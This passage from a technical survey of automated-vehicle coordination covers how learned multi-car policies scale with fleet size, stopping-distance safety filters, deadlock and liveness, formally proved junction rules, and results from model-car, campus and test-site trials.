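to each car's cost, which pulls the car's own plan towards the safe version. If $\rho$ is too small, the cars' own plans remain unsafe. If it is too large, the plans hardly change from one round to the next. Engineers often set such values by hand. Deep Coordinator uses a small neural network to choose them separately for each car and moment of the plan, over 30 rounds. The network makes each choice from data about one car at one moment, along with the average violation of the constraints, so it works with any number of cars.

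Kuperman and colleagues trained the junction version on scenes with eight cars and ran it with 12 and 16. They also tested cars crossing an open field with obstacles, and four-rotor drones. The table gives the largest constraint violation in each plan after 30 rounds, averaged over 20 problems. The last column compares Deep Coordinator's running time with the time the hand-tuned optimiser needed to reach a similar objective value.

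| Task | Vehicles | Violation, Deep Coordinator | Violation, hand-tuned optimiser | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars at a junction | 8 (training size) | 0.081 | 0.100 | 6.2 times |
| Cars at a junction | 12 | 0.092 | 0.152 | 5.9 times |
| Cars at a junction | 16 | 0.293 | 0.314 | 23.3 times |
| Cars in an obstacle field | 15 (training size) | 0.073 | 0.395 | 9.4 times |
| Cars in an obstacle field | 60 | 0.125 | 0.515 | 9.8 times |
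| Quadrotors | 10 (training size) | 0.061 | 0.158 | 6.2 times |
| Quadrotors | 80 | 0.279 | 0.389 | 30.9 times |

At the junction, the speed-up stayed steady and then grew as cars were added, but the largest constraint violation more than tripled between 8 and 16 cars. Spacing violations are measured in metres, so a value of 0.293 means that two cars come about 29 cm closer than the planner allows. The average cost per car fell slightly over the same range. Judged only by speed and cost, the method would seem to work better with 16 cars than with 8.

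The hand-tuned optimiser's violations rose just as steeply, so the decline is not specific to learning. The problem became harder because more cars were sharing the same two roads, each 10 m wide. The researchers enlarged the obstacle field along with the fleet, so each car had similar surroundings at every fleet size. Violations there were much smaller with 60 cars than at the junction with 16. The number of vehicles sharing a conflict zone is a better guide to difficulty than the total number in the scene.

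Cost alone is a misleading measure of a plan. In the same study, a standard rule for adjusting $\rho$ found plans for 16 cars at about half the cost of Deep Coordinator's, but those plans saved time and effort by letting the cars come far too close, with an average largest violation of 1.4.

### More vehicles than in training

Testing a policy with more vehicles than it trained on shows whether it has learned how to give way in general or only how to handle a familiar number of neighbours. Results so far range from a small drop in performance to a collapse.

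| Study | Type of vehicle | Trained on | Tested on | Reference | Result at the larger size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amiri | Simulated cars at a junction | 6 | 10 | None | Episodes with a collision rose from 4.1% to 42.3% |
| Lifshits and colleagues | Simulated cars at a junction | 3 controlled | 5 controlled | None | 94 of 100 episodes succeeded |
| Kuperman and colleagues | Simulated cars at a junction | 8 | 12 and 16 | Hand-tuned optimiser | Largest violation rose from 0.081 to 0.293 |
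| Koirala and Campbell | Simulated mobile robots | 4 | 6 and 8 | Expert policy with data on every robot | Success fell from 97% to 92%; the expert's fell from 100% to 98% |

*Learning Communication-Conditioned Generative Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance* (Koirala and Campbell, 2026) is the only study in the table that compares a decentralised policy with a better-informed one at both sizes. Koirala and Campbell trained robots to imitate an expert policy that had data on every other robot. Each robot observes only its nearest neighbour, but the robots also exchange short messages whose content they learn during training. An attention step combines the messages, so the number of robots can change.

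The gap to the expert grew from 3 to 6 percentage points. Success is measured per robot, so this understates the change for the group. With four robots and 97 percent success, an average of 0.12 robots fail per scene. With eight robots and 92 percent success, the average is 0.64, more than five times as many. The failure rate per scene matters more at a junction, where one stuck car can block the rest.

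Without messages, the robots' success rate was 31 percent in scenes with four robots and 52 percent in scenes with eight. Adding robots would be expected to make coordination harder, so the two sets of scenes probably differ in other ways, such as how often the robots' paths cross. Each size also had only ten test scenarios, so a few unusual layouts could change the averages.

When two of the robots headed straight for their goals and ignored the others, the success rate fell to 80 percent with four robots and 79 percent with eight, compared with 90 and 95 percent for the expert. A policy for mixed traffic would face the same problem with human drivers, who do not send learned messages. These percentages are not estimates for road traffic, though, because small circular robots in open space can turn away from a conflict, which cars in a lane often cannot do.

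Amiri's result is the clearest evidence that learned policies for cars may do worse as the number of vehicles grows, but the test does not separate the effect of the policy's limited neighbour slots from that of denser traffic. The robots' messages do not depend on a limited number of slots, which may be one reason their success rate fell much less. The five-car test by Lifshits and colleagues is less demanding because it may not have made the traffic any denser.

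None of these tests measures how far a learned driving policy falls behind a solved optimum as cars are added. The expert in the robot study is itself a learned policy, and the potential game in the CoopDistill tests does not search for the best order. Kuperman and colleagues ran their optimiser until it converged, but only at the training sizes of eight cars at the junction and 15 in the obstacle field. Deep Coordinator's plans had similar costs to the converged ones but larger violations. The converged plans are themselves only local optima, so no small change would improve them, but a different passing order might.

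Learned policies can be compared with exact solutions for larger groups if the problem is simple enough. Xu and colleagues exhaustively checked passing orders for 20 cars, but they used the results to evaluate a tree search, not a learned driving policy. Running a learned policy on scenes with 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 cars, and solving the same scenes exactly under the same minimum gaps, would show whether the policy's extra delay per car stays constant or grows with the number of cars.

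## How safety filters limit what a learned policy can do

A safety filter checks each action a driving policy proposes and changes or replaces any that could lead to a collision. Because it acts between the policy and the car's controls, it can prevent a crash even when the policy chooses badly. How much protection it gives depends on its assumptions about brakes, sensors, radio messages and other road users.

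### Why a collision penalty gives no guarantee

Training maximises average reward, so a collision penalty discourages crashes but does not rule them out. Under the reward that Lifshits and colleagues used, crashing scores 350 points less than crossing, and crossing a second sooner adds 5 points. A policy therefore raises its average score with any manoeuvre that saves a second and adds less than about 1.4 percentage points to the risk of a crash. Even if the collision penalty were 30,000 points instead of 300, a manoeuvre that saves a second would still raise the average score if it caused less than about one extra crash in every 6,000 uses.

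Rare crashes barely affect average reward or average delay. A policy that crashes in one of every 100,000 training scenes loses an average of only 0.0035 points per scene.

A policy may also drive worse on roads it has not trained on. In *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026) trained ten policies with penalties for collisions and near-collisions. The policies collided with other vehicles or lane boundaries 0.86 times per kilometre on the layout where they had trained and 1.27 times per kilometre on an unfamiliar one.

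### A filter built from stopping distance

Suppose one car occupies a conflict zone and another is approaching it at speed $v$, with its front bumper a distance $d$ away. The second car can brake at a rate $b$ after a reaction delay $\tau$. It travels $v\tau$ before the brakes act and $v^2/(2b)$ while they bring it to a stop. The distance left over is

$$h=d-v\tau-\frac{v^2}{2b}$$

As long as $h$ is not negative, the car can still stop before the zone. The distance $d$ shrinks at the rate $v$, and the speed changes at the rate of the acceleration $a$, so

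$$\dot h=-v-a\left(\tau+\frac{v}{b}\right)$$

The filter requires $\dot h\ge-\alpha h$, where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. With $\alpha$ at 1 per second, a car with 10 m to spare may use up that distance at 10 m/s, and a car with 1 m to spare at 1 m/s. The spare distance can therefore shrink towards zero but not pass it. Solving for the acceleration gives

$$a\le\frac{\alpha h-v}{\tau+v/b}$$

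A car travelling at 15 m/s that can brake at 6 m/s² after a 0.3-second delay needs 23.25 m to stop. At 40 m from the zone, it has 16.75 m to spare, and the filter limits its acceleration to about +0.6 m/s². At 30 m, it has 6.75 m to spare, and the limit is −2.9 m/s², which means the car must brake. If the policy proposes accelerating at 2 m/s² at either distance, the filter replaces that with the limit. If the policy proposes braking harder than the limit requires, the filter changes nothing.

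When the spare distance reaches zero, the limit for this car is −5.4 m/s², which its brakes can still deliver. The required braking never exceeds full braking while $h$ is zero or positive, so a car that starts in a safe state always has a permitted action.

A function with this property is a control barrier function. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) sets out the general theory, in which the filter picks the permitted action closest to the one proposed. An early application, in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016), was cruise control with limited braking force. Ames and colleagues also describe a general way to build $h$, which is to choose an evasive manoeuvre, such as hard braking, and set $h$ to the smallest safety margin that would occur during it. This method gives the stopping-distance formula if the manoeuvre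 is to hold speed for $\tau$ seconds and then brake fully.

The constant $\alpha$ determines how early the filter acts. At 40 m, with $\alpha$ at 0.5 per second, the same car would have to brake at 2.4 m/s², but with $\alpha$ at 2 it could accelerate as hard as its engine allows. A low value makes the car brake gently long before the zone, which may be unnecessary if the other car is about to leave.

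Wet roads and late messages change the limit substantially. The table shows the same car at 15 m/s on a dry road, on a wet road where it can brake at only 4 m/s², and on a dry road where the message that the zone is occupied may arrive half a second late.

| Conditions | Spare distance at 40 m | Limit at 40 m | Spare distance at 30 m | Limit at 30 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road | 16.8 m | +0.6 m/s² | 6.8 m | −2.9 m/s² |
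| Wet road | 7.4 m | −1.9 m/s² | −2.6 m | −4.4 m/s² |
| Late message | 9.3 m | −1.7 m/s² | −0.8 m | −4.8 m/s² |

At 30 m on the wet road, the limit requires harder braking than the brakes can deliver, so the filter has no safe action left. It should have slowed the car earlier, which it can do only with a correct estimate of the grip. A filter that still assumed braking of 6 m/s² would let the car get as close as 23.25 m to the zone at 15 m/s. Braking at 4 m/s² from there, the car would enter the zone at about 6 m/s, even if the brakes responded instantly.

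### Why looking one step ahead is not enough

Many filters use the current gap between vehicles as $h$ and leave out the stopping distance. Xu and colleagues explain why this fails when braking is limited. Suppose a filter runs ten times a second and lets the gap to a stopped car shrink by at most 10 percent per step. A car at 15 m/s covers 1.5 m per step, so the filter does nothing until the gap is down to 15 m, but the car needs almost 19 m to stop. Obeying the rule would then require braking at 15 m/s², two and a half times the car's maximum.

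Their own filter looks further ahead. At each step, it simulates every vehicle braking as hard as possible along its route until all have stopped, and finds the smallest margin $B$ in that simulation beyond the required clearance. An action is permitted only if

$$B_{k+1}\ge(1-\lambda)B_k$$

where $k$ counts the steps and $\lambda$ is the largest fraction of the margin that may disappear in one step. If full braking is safe now, it will still be safe after one step of full braking. The filter therefore always has at least one permitted action, a property known as recursive feasibility.

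### Who yields, and when limits conflict

The stopping-distance filter assumes that another car already occupies the zone. When two cars approach an empty zone, a separate mechanism must decide which of them treats it as occupied. *Neuromorphic Decision Dynamics for Deadlock-free Safe Navigation in Congested Environments* (2026) divides the problem into three parts: which other agents an agent conflicts with, how much each conflict matters, and who should pass first. Reservations and ranked claims can decide who passes first, and the filter can then ensure that the other car is able to stop.

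Limits from different vehicles may also conflict. Suppose a car must brake at 2.9 m/s² or more to stay out of the zone, but must brake at less than 2 m/s² to avoid being hit by the car close behind. No acceleration satisfies both limits. Xu and colleagues avoid such conflicts by testing every limit against the same manoeuvre, in which all vehicles brake fully at once. If that manoeuvre is safe for every pair of vehicles at the start, it satisfies all the limits at once. In this example, the filter would have made the following car leave more room earlier.

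A further problem is that two cars may use the same spare room at the same moment. Suppose full braking would leave them 2.1 m apart, the required clearance is 0.1 m, and the filter lets them use half of the remaining 2 m in one step. If each car used the whole metre, they would lose 2 m between them. The filter therefore gives car $i$ a share of the metre,

$$\rho_{ij}=\frac{f_{ij}+\ell}{f_{ij}+f_{ji}+2\ell}$$

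where $f_{ij}$ is how far car $j$ is ahead of car $i$, or zero if it is not ahead, and $\ell$ is a vehicle length of 4.6 m. A car following 20 m behind another gets 84 percent of the spare room, and the leading car gets 16 percent. Xu and colleagues prove that any shares adding up to one keep the cars apart, so the formula affects only efficiency. Each car needs the positions, speeds and routes of its neighbours at every step, but not their planned actions.

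They tested the filter on ten policies chosen for their frequent collisions. The simulated cars drove on copies of a real roundabout (16 vehicles) and a real intersection (12 vehicles) in Aachen, Germany. Each filter had 60 one-minute runs. In the table, the guarantee lapses if, at any point in a run, it would no longer be safe for all vehicles to brake fully.

| Filter | Collisions per km | Runs where the guarantee lapsed | Switches to full braking per 1,000 vehicle-steps | Arrivals per second |
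|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 60 | Not applicable | 0.87 |
| Best one-step filter | 0.25 | 60 | Not applicable | 1.12 |
| Accept the action or brake fully | 0 | 0 | 65.7 | 1.18 |
| Full-braking simulation, decentralised | 0 | 0 | 3.3 | 1.20 |
| Full-braking simulation, central | 0 | 0 | 7.4 | 1.21 |

When a one-step filter was used, every collision followed a moment when the filter permitted no action. More vehicles reached their destinations with a filter, but this does not show that filtering reduces delay in normal driving, because vehicles that collided had to start again on a new route and the unfiltered policies lost much of their progress this way.

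The last two rows allow a rare direct comparison of central and decentralised control, because both versions use the same safety test. The central version took longer than the available 0.1 seconds per step once there were 20 vehicles. The decentralised version averaged only 8 milliseconds with 50 vehicles, because each car considers only neighbours close enough to matter. Dividing up the spare room in advance reduced average speed only slightly. The decentralised version's average speed was within 1 percent of the central version's for up to 20 vehicles, and at most 5 percent lower in denser traffic.

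Reducing $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 0.1 had a larger effect, lowering arrivals from 1.20 to 1.02 per second. There were no collisions at either setting.

### Safety and liveness

A filter that stops every car before the conflict zone prevents all collisions there but lets no car through. In computer science, safety means that bad events never happen, and liveness means that good events eventually do. Ames and colleagues trace this distinction to Leslie Lamport's 1977 work on computer programs. *A Knowledge-Based Analysis of Intersection Protocols* (Alpturer, Halpern and van der Meyden, 2024) defines safety at a junction as having no collisions and liveness as every vehicle eventually getting through.

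Cars that are individually safe can still deadlock. Suppose two cars approach an empty zone and each treats it as belonging to the other. Their stopping-distance filters bring them to a halt at its edge, where distance to the zone, speed and spare distance are all zero, so the acceleration limit is zero too. Even if both policies command the cars to move off at every step, the filters will cancel those commands.

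*The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* (Grover, Liu and Sycara, 2022) proves a similar result for two robots that drive straight towards each other to reach goals on the far side. Under a common type of barrier filter, they always deadlock, even if one heads for its goal more aggressively than the other. They stop exactly the minimum safe distance apart, where any movement towards a goal would break the safety limit. Small random movements can separate them, but they may deadlock again. The proof assumes robots that can change their velocity instantly, so it does not carry over directly to cars, but the cause is the same, because the filter treats safety as a strict requirement and progress only as a preference.

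Vehicles can also deadlock without explicit safety filters. *STCLocker* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a car going straight on and an oncoming car turning left, each of which stops to let the other pass. To detect such cases, its program draws an arrow from each stopped car to any car whose predicted path blocks it. A closed loop of arrows is a deadlock. The program searches for deadlocks by adjusting routes and starting times so that cars reach shared space together. In simulation, it produced 188.2 deadlocks on average, compared with 58.8 for the best alternative method. Because the program seeks out deadlocks, these counts do not indicate how often they would occur in ordinary traffic. One of the two driving systems tested lets cars cooperate by radio, so a radio link alone evidently does not prevent deadlock.

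One remedy is to break the symmetry before the vehicles stop. *Deadlock-free, Safe, and Decentralized Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (2023) compares the direction between two robots with the direction of their relative motion. If the two directions nearly line up, the robots are heading for a standoff, and the method speeds up the slightly faster one so that it clears the crossing point before the other arrives. If both are a distance $d$ away and the first must travel a further $l$ to clear, its speed has to be about $1+l/d$ times the other's. For cars that need 7 m to clear a zone, this ratio is 1.35 at 20 m and 2 at 7 m, so acting early takes a much smaller change of speed. *LIVEPOINT* (2025) uses the same idea with a ratio of at least 2.

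Preventing deadlock does not guarantee liveness. A car on a side road may wait indefinitely for a gap in continuous main-road traffic, even though the main-road cars are not waiting for it. Liveness is also harder to test than safety. A simulation can record a collision, but it cannot show that a car still waiting after 60 seconds would never have crossed. Establishing liveness requires a proof or a rule that sets a maximum waiting time. The proofs by Xu and colleagues cover only collisions.

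### Using barrier terms in training

Instead of correcting actions afterwards, designers can use the barrier condition to train the policy. Xu and Alrifaee (2026), in *Beyond Safety Filtering*, tested this in May 2026 on a simulated four-way intersection with several lanes. The cars were scale models with a wheelbase of 16 cm and a top speed of 1 m/s, and each received the others' states by radio. For every proposed action, the program calculates a value $\psi$ that is negative if the action breaks the barrier condition. It turns this into a penalty

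$$p(\psi)=-\min\left\{\max\left\{-\frac{\psi}{\psi_{\text{th}}},\,0\right\},\,1\right\}$$

where $\psi_{\text{th}}$ is the size of violation that earns the full penalty of −1. The cars also earn a reward for moving forward along their routes. A policy can thus learn from a dangerous action even when no crash follows.

Xu and Alrifaee compared this reward with one that penalises short distances and one that penalises short times to collision. They scored each policy over 60 seconds, adding a point for every vehicle that reached its exit and deducting one for every collision and a small amount for uncomfortable driving. They tried 9 settings of the barrier reward, 24 of the distance reward and 20 of the time-to-collision reward.

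| Reward | Average score | Standard deviation across settings | Best score | Filter activation for the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier | 7.2 | 1.1 | 8.5 | 1.3% |
| Time to collision | −2.3 | 3.7 | 7.7 | 1.9% |
| Distance | −2.8 | 3.3 | 4.5 | 10.0% |

Filter activation measures how strongly a barrier filter would have corrected the policy's actions. The researchers calculated these corrections but never applied them to the cars.

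The barrier reward's main advantage is that it needs little tuning. The best time-to-collision policy scored fairly close to the best barrier policy, and the large difference in average scores depends on which settings the researchers tried. The scores are also a poor measure of safety, because each collision cancels out only one arrival. Before the deduction for comfort, a policy with 20 arrivals and 11 collisions would score higher than one with 8 arrivals and no collisions.

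The barrier reward still only penalises dangerous driving and does not prevent it. The program averages the penalties over all the other vehicles and then over three types of constraint. With eight vehicles, the worst possible violation against one of them loses about 0.05 points per step, whereas driving forward at full speed earns up to 0.1.

Later experiments by Xu and colleagues suggest that the choice of barrier matters more than whether there is one. On familiar layouts, policies trained with a one-step barrier reward had 0.71 collisions per kilometre, not much better than the 0.86 with a time-to-collision reward, and on unfamiliar layouts they did worse, with 1.61 against 1.27. A reward based on the full-braking simulation reduced the rate to 0.05 on familiar layouts, while arrivals fell only from 1.08 to 1.05 per second. But even these policies had 0.59 collisions per kilometre on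 unfamiliar layouts, so they would still need a filter there.

Running the filter during training creates a different risk, because the policy may come to depend on it. If the filter corrects every dangerous action without a penalty, training does not discourage the policy from proposing them. Xu and colleagues therefore deducted points in proportion to each correction. No collisions occurred during further training with the filter. Afterwards, the policies had 0.04 collisions per kilometre with the filter off, compared with 0.89 before. With the filter on, it changed 6.1 percent of their actions, down from 13.7 percent.

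### Falling back to a checked plan

A simpler filter accepts the policy's action if a safe fallback would still be available afterwards, and otherwise carries out the fallback immediately. In the tests on the Aachen layouts, this filter was as safe as one that adjusts the action, and almost as many vehicles arrived. However, it switched cars to full braking about 20 times as often, which passengers and drivers behind would notice.

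A safety filter can fall back on a complete plan instead of an emergency stop. CoopDistill's joint check, for example, falls back on a central planner's accelerations. This may keep traffic moving, but the protection is only as good as the planner and the simulation used to check it.

A planner can also discard dangerous options before it chooses, as Lin and colleagues' tree search for roundabouts does. It predicts human drivers with the Intelligent Driver Model plus random deviations, which are 2.3 times as large in the outer lane as in the inner one. It requires more distance between vehicles when their speeds or headings differ. Lin and colleagues counted how often one vehicle entered a stretch of road too soon after another had left it. This happened in 1.0 percent of cases when all vehicles were automated and 3.2 percent when half were human-driven. The method can account for drivers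 without radios, but its safety thresholds rest on a statistical model, so they reduce the risk of a collision without eliminating it.

### Formally proved rules

A formal proof covers every situation that fits its assumptions, including ones that no simulation has tried. Loos and Platzer, in *Safe Intersections* (2011), proved that two cars on crossing roads cannot collide if they and a traffic light follow certain rules. A car may brake at any time but may accelerate only if its light is green or it has already passed the light. A light may turn green only if the other is red. It may turn from yellow to red only if the car has passed it or is further away than

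$$\frac{v^2}{2B}+\left(\frac{A}{B}+1\right)\left(\frac{A}{2}\varepsilon^2+v\varepsilon\right)$$

where $B$ is the car's braking rate, $A$ its maximum acceleration and $\varepsilon$ the longest time between updates. For a car at 15 m/s that can brake at 6 m/s² and accelerate at 3, with updates at least every 0.3 seconds, the distance is 25.7 m. The stopping-distance filter needs only 23.25 m because it assumes that the car holds its speed during the delay. The proof allows for a car that accelerates until it receives the news.

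The theorem prover KeYmaera checked the argument. The two parts about cars obeying red lights took almost 350,000 steps, 821 of them done by hand. The proof would still hold if a learned policy chose the accelerations, as long as a filter enforced the rules.

The rules cover a much simpler case than real traffic. Each road has one car, which is modelled as a point with no length, accurate data and brakes that act instantly. A car must start braking for a red light however far away it is, which Loos and Platzer acknowledge is inefficient. They left liveness (a guarantee that cars eventually get through) to future work, and their rules would allow both lights to stay red forever.

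Alpturer and colleagues prove liveness as well as safety, but in a more abstract model. Traffic moves in rounds, and in each round the car at the front of a lane either crosses or waits. They start with a policy that assigns turns using a view of the whole junction, then convert it into rules that each car can follow using only what it knows. Here, a car knows a fact if that fact is true in every situation consistent with its sensor readings and messages. The proofs cover transmitters that fail permanently or lose some messages, and the same approach can handle older cars without radios. The model leaves out speed and braking, so a real car would also need a stopping-distance filter.

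Other researchers check a junction's rules by computing which states are safe. In *Ensuring Safety at Intelligent Intersections*, Munhoz Arfvidsson, Jiang and colleagues (2024) write the required behaviour in a formal language and calculate whether vehicles can satisfy it. They demonstrated the method on a simulated T-junction with a central manager. The calculation uses Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis, which is hard to apply to many cars at once because computation time grows exponentially with the number of variables describing the vehicles. Researchers have also begun to apply theorem provers to learned controllers, as in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025).

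### What the guarantees assume

| Method | Braking | Sensing and messages | Unconnected road users | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-braking filter of Xu and colleagues | Known limits, 6 m/s² for cars | Accurate states and routes, no message delay | None | Average speed up to 5% below the central version |
| Barrier reward of Xu and Alrifaee | Up to 5 m/s² for model cars | Other cars' states by radio | None | Delay not reported |
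| Proved rules of Loos and Platzer | Known rate, immediate effect | Accurate updates within a fixed time | None | Delay not measured |
| Proved protocols of Alpturer and colleagues | Not modelled | Correct lane position, some messages may fail | Cars without radios | Delay not measured |

Small errors can break these assumptions. Xu and colleagues' filter keeps vehicles only 10 cm apart. If a car at 50 km/h can brake at 5 m/s² instead of 6, it needs an extra 3.2 m to stop. At the same speed, a position report that is 0.1 seconds old is off by 1.4 m. A real system would need much larger margins, and the tests do not show how much delay those would add.

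The same caution applies to the most favourable result, in which Xu and colleagues replaced 1,264 recorded human-driven cars and vans at the Aachen roundabout with filtered learned policies. Each started when and where the human had. The median travel time fell from 12.0 to 10.3 seconds, with no collisions over 115 km, but the driving was about four times as jerky. Most of the time was saved at the entry, because the policies were likely to enter ahead of a circulating vehicle that was more than 1.4 seconds away, whereas people waited for a gap of about 3.9 seconds. The filter does not enforce right of way, and in one case the circulating vehicle had to brake from 8.8 to about 3 m/s. A human driver might not have braked in time, but every vehicle in the test was connected and ran the same filter.

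The researchers also left out periods with pedestrians or cyclists, who do not broadcast their routes or brake on request. One approach is to set rules for them too. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) bases its proofs on responsibility-sensitive safety, a set of driving rules that also places duties on other road users, including pedestrians. Such a proof does not cover a pedestrian who breaks the rules.

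The alternative is to assume the worst, which makes travel slower. A car at 15 m/s with the brakes and delay of the earlier example takes 2.8 seconds to stop, long enough for a pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s to cover 4.2 m. The filter would have to treat all the road within 4.2 m of the pedestrian as occupied. If a building hides everything beyond 10 m, the car must assume someone could be standing just out of sight, and the stopping-distance formula limits it to about 9 m/s on a dry road, or 7 m/s if it can brake at only 3 m/s².

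## Tests with real vehicles and experience from robotaxi fleets

Real cars measure positions with some error and brake a moment after the command, and the human drivers around them do not follow a formula. Three recent physical experiments tested coordination methods under some of these conditions. Beerwerth, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot MARL Benchmark in the Cyber-Physical Mobility Lab*, ran a learned policy on model cars. *How Roadside Units Enhance Intersection Safety?* adds a campus trial to its simulations of a learned central controller. Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cooperative Driving in Mixed Traffic*, tested a hand-designed planner based on a potential game, the same kind of method as the central reference in CoopDistill.

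| Test | Vehicles | Layout | Who decides | What they communicate | Learned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beerwerth and colleagues | 3 model cars | Intersection, motorway loop and ramps | A separate policy for each car, all run on one outside computer | Camera positions in, planned paths out | Yes |
| *How Roadside Units Enhance Intersection Safety?* | 1 real car, 1 virtual | Campus junction, with a crossing and a merging route | Roadside computer | Sensor data in, steering and speed commands out | Yes |
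| Fang and colleagues | 2 or 3 real automated cars among 5 to 12 vehicles | Intersections and roundabouts at a test site | Joint planner | Positions, speeds and recommended actions | No |

### Model cars

The cars in the Cyber-Physical Mobility Lab (CPM Lab) are 22 cm long, one-eighteenth of full size. Beerwerth and colleagues trained their policy with MAPPO in a simulator, using four cars and only the intersection part of the map. They then ran it on the whole map with three cars and no further training.

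The policy is decentralised, but in this test an outside computer ran it for all three cars. A ceiling camera measured every car's position, so no car had to detect another. The computer calculated each car's observation, ran the policy and broadcast the paths to follow. The test therefore doesn't show how well the policy would work with onboard sensors or blocked views.

The researchers compared the original simulator, the physical lab and a "digital twin", which is a more detailed simulation with sensor errors, delays and a vehicle model fitted to recordings of the real cars.

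| Environment | Collisions between cars per 100 m | Share of distance outside the lane | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original simulator | 0.37 | 46% | 0.76 m/s |
| Digital twin | 2.10 | 39% | 0.77 m/s |
| Physical lab | 4.49 | 41% | 0.73 m/s |

Each environment had 27 runs of 18 seconds. At these speeds, the three cars together cover about 40 m per run, so the rates correspond to roughly 4 collisions in the simulator, 24 in the twin and 48 in the lab. The rise from the simulator to the twin is too large to attribute to chance. The rise from the twin to the lab is less certain because results varied so much between runs that the difference is less than twice its standard error.

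The first rise also has more than one possible cause. In the original simulator, the policy's commands act on the car directly. In the twin and the lab, a separate controller turns them into a smooth path and makes the car follow it. Beerwerth and colleagues credit this controller with the better lane keeping in the twin, but the policy never trained with it, so it may also have contributed to the collisions. The twin and the lab use the same control system, so comparing them isolates the effect of real hardware more cleanly.

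The policy was already weak in the simulator, where its cars were outside their lanes for nearly half the distance, and it had no safety filter. The result is therefore more a warning about unfiltered policies than an estimate of how much performance learned policies in general would lose on real roads.

The researchers limited the evaluation to three physical cars because preliminary trials with five led to frequent collisions and repeated manual interventions. The policy could run with five cars without any change, but it could not drive them safely. This may be the study's most telling result about fleet size, although no collision rate is given for the five-car trials.

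Model cars are also easier to stop than full-size cars. At 0.73 m/s, with braking of up to 5 m/s², they can stop in about 5 cm, a quarter of their length. Scaled up by 18, that speed is 13 m/s. A full-size car braking at 6 m/s² from that speed needs about 14 m to stop, or three times its length. A late decision that a model car can still correct might cause a crash at full size.

### A roadside computer and one real car

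The roadside trial took place on the campus of the Institute of Science Tokyo. A computer beside the junction used its own laser scanner and data from the real car to map the traffic, including pedestrians hidden from the car. When the car came within 25 m, the computer took control of the car's steering and speed. The computer's driving policy was trained first on recorded traffic and then in a simulator.

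The second car existed only in the computer's model of the junction. On one route it crossed the real car's path, and on the other the real car had to merge into the road the virtual car was on. The researchers chose a virtual car to avoid the cost and danger of running two real ones on a busy campus, but this meant that only one of the two coordinated cars could have problems with its tyres, brakes or sensors.

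For comparison, the real car drove itself with Autoware while the roadside computer sent it only information about its surroundings.

| Measure | Car decides | Roadside computer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from pedestrian when stopped | 3.2 m | 8.5 m |
| Time spent stopped | 6.8 s | 4.5 s |
| Total time to pass | 15.2 s | 12.1 s |
| Time to compute a decision | 74 ms | 42 ms |

This comparison is fairer than the one in the study's simulations, where the Autoware cars had only their own local view. Both versions received the roadside data, so extra information cannot explain the shorter passing time. However, they used different driving programs, and Autoware may brake later and restart more slowly than the learned policy whichever computer it runs on. Running the learned policy inside the car would separate the effect of the program from the effect of where it runs. The faster decisions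 may also be partly due to hardware, since the roadside computer had a newer and more powerful graphics processor than the car's laptop.

None of the four metrics measures the gap between the two controlled cars. The trial shows that a learned central controller can steer a real car past a hidden pedestrian over ordinary Wi-Fi, but it provides little evidence of how well the controller coordinates traffic.

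It also shows how easily a simulation can leave out delay. The simulated tests, which had 20 vehicles with six under control, used a fixed delay of 50 ms for sending and computing commands. In the real system, processing the sensor data took about 29 ms, transmission 8.5 ms, the decision 42 ms and the car's response 100 ms, for a total of about 180 ms. A car at 10 m/s travels 1.8 m in that time, compared with 0.5 m in 50 ms. The measurements also leave out the time it takes to join the Wi-Fi network. At 10 m/s, a car covers the 25 m to the junction in 2.5 seconds, so taking even one second to connect would use up much of the time available for coordination. The car's own software keeps driving until the handover is complete.

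### A potential game at a test site

Fang and colleagues tested their planner at Tongji Small Town, a site for automated vehicles, with safety drivers on board. The cars shared a digital scene with virtual human-driven vehicles, and the planner updated its decisions ten times a second. The planner compares each human driver's behaviour with its prediction and adjusts its estimate of how assertive the driver is.

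The first test used two automated cars running a commercial start-up's software and a third car with a human driver. All three accelerated for about 8 seconds, braked abruptly as they neared one another, and became deadlocked. The human driver soon pulled away, but the automated cars remained stopped even after that car had gone, and their safety drivers had to intervene at about 24 and 35 seconds.

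The researchers then ran their own planner with three virtual vehicles added. The planner first gave one of the automated cars priority, but a virtual driver who was supposed to yield kept accelerating. The planner revised its estimate of that driver and slowed the automated car, and every vehicle got through.

This scene was harder in some ways, but unlike in the first scene, the human driver had a device showing the planner's recommended speeds. The driver could ignore the advice and at first considered accelerating, but followed it after seeing other vehicles approach fast. The two runs therefore differ in the vehicles, the layout of the encounter and what the human was told, as well as in the software. They are good evidence that real automated cars can deadlock, but weaker evidence that the potential game would have prevented that particular deadlock.

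The same study's simulations give a reason to distrust earlier simulated results. Fang and colleagues modelled human drivers on recordings from an intersection in Shanghai, dividing them into aggressive, normal and conservative types. With these drivers, five of the six other coordination methods they tested succeeded less often as the share of CAVs rose. The researchers suggest that earlier studies found the opposite because they used the Intelligent Driver Model, which in effect makes human drivers take turns in order of arrival. Running the same methods with both driver models would show whether that is the cause.

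None of the three tests used a learned policy in full-size cars that each make their own decisions, and none measured the gap between its results and those of an optimal central plan.

### Standoffs between robotaxis

Commercial robotaxis meet one another in traffic every day, but the incidents that reach the news are not controlled tests. Bystanders film the cars that get stuck and ignore those that pass smoothly, so nobody can work out a failure rate from the videos. The companies also use their own driving software, not the policies that researchers have published.

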